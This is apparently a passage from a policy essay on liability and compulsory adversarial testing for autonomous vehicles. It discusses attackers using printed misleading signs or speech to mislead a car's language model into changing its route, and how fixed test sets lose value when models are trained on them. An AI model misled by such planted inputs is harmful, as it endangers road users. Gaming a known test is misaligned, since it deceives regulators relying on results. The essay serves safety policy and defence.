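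Attackers are often hard to find and can rarely pay for a serious injury, so victims need someone else to claim from. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. It can limit its liability if the owner made forbidden changes to the software. An attacker who misleads the car with a sign doesn't change the software, so the victim should still be paid.

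The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. A manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced because an attacker also contributed to the harm, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective. If the defect was in a model from another company, that supplier may be liable too. Manufacturers can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product, but each published experiment with signs weakens this argument.

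In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. A company could argue that the attacker's crime, rather than its car, caused the injury. Courts often reject this defence when the crime was foreseeable, and the company's own test results could become important evidence that it was. That gives companies a reason to fix the flaws they find, but it could also lead cautious lawyers to discourage testing.

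### Whether tests against attackers should be compulsory

Companies largely choose which attacks to test and what to publish. Compulsory tests would give buyers, cities and insurers results they could compare. They would also identify weak systems before someone attacks them, for example with a printed sign, and would stop companies from gaining an advantage by skipping tests.

Besides costing money, compulsory tests could lead to injuries by delaying services that are safer than human drivers. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers have. If a test delayed an equally safe service by ten million miles, and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 31 extra injury crashes. The test would have to prevent more harm than that to be worthwhile. Frequent updates make the problem worse, because fully testing each one could delay urgent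 fixes. A short test for every update and a full one each year would reduce the delay, but small robot companies would still find the tests harder to afford than Waymo would.

Disclosing test results could also help attackers. A sign that works against one car may work against others that use a similar model, and printing a sign takes less time than retraining a model. Testers could publish the method, the success rates and the number of attempts, and send the working signs only to the manufacturer and the authority. This still carries some risk because, under Regulation 155, authorities share approvals and supporting documents through a common database. A thief who copied working signs from it could use them in attacks.

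Outsiders can't check a secret test because they can't repeat it. But a fixed set of signs would lose its value once companies trained their models on it. The authority should therefore keep some signs secret, replace them regularly and employ its own attackers.

The case for compulsory testing is strongest for driverless machines whose language model can change the path or destination. It is weaker for a voice assistant in a car with an attentive driver, who can correct a wrong address.

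For cars, regulators could start with the small step of adding misleading signs and speech to the threats listed in the annex to Regulation 155. Every manufacturer would then have to assess them, because an authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered every threat in the annex. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group responsible for the regulation did not include this change in its current work in September 2026. The group was considering approvals for individual components, which might eventually let an authority examine a supplier's model directly. The automated-driving rules will also change, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that final drafts of the next amendments may not be ready until January 2029.
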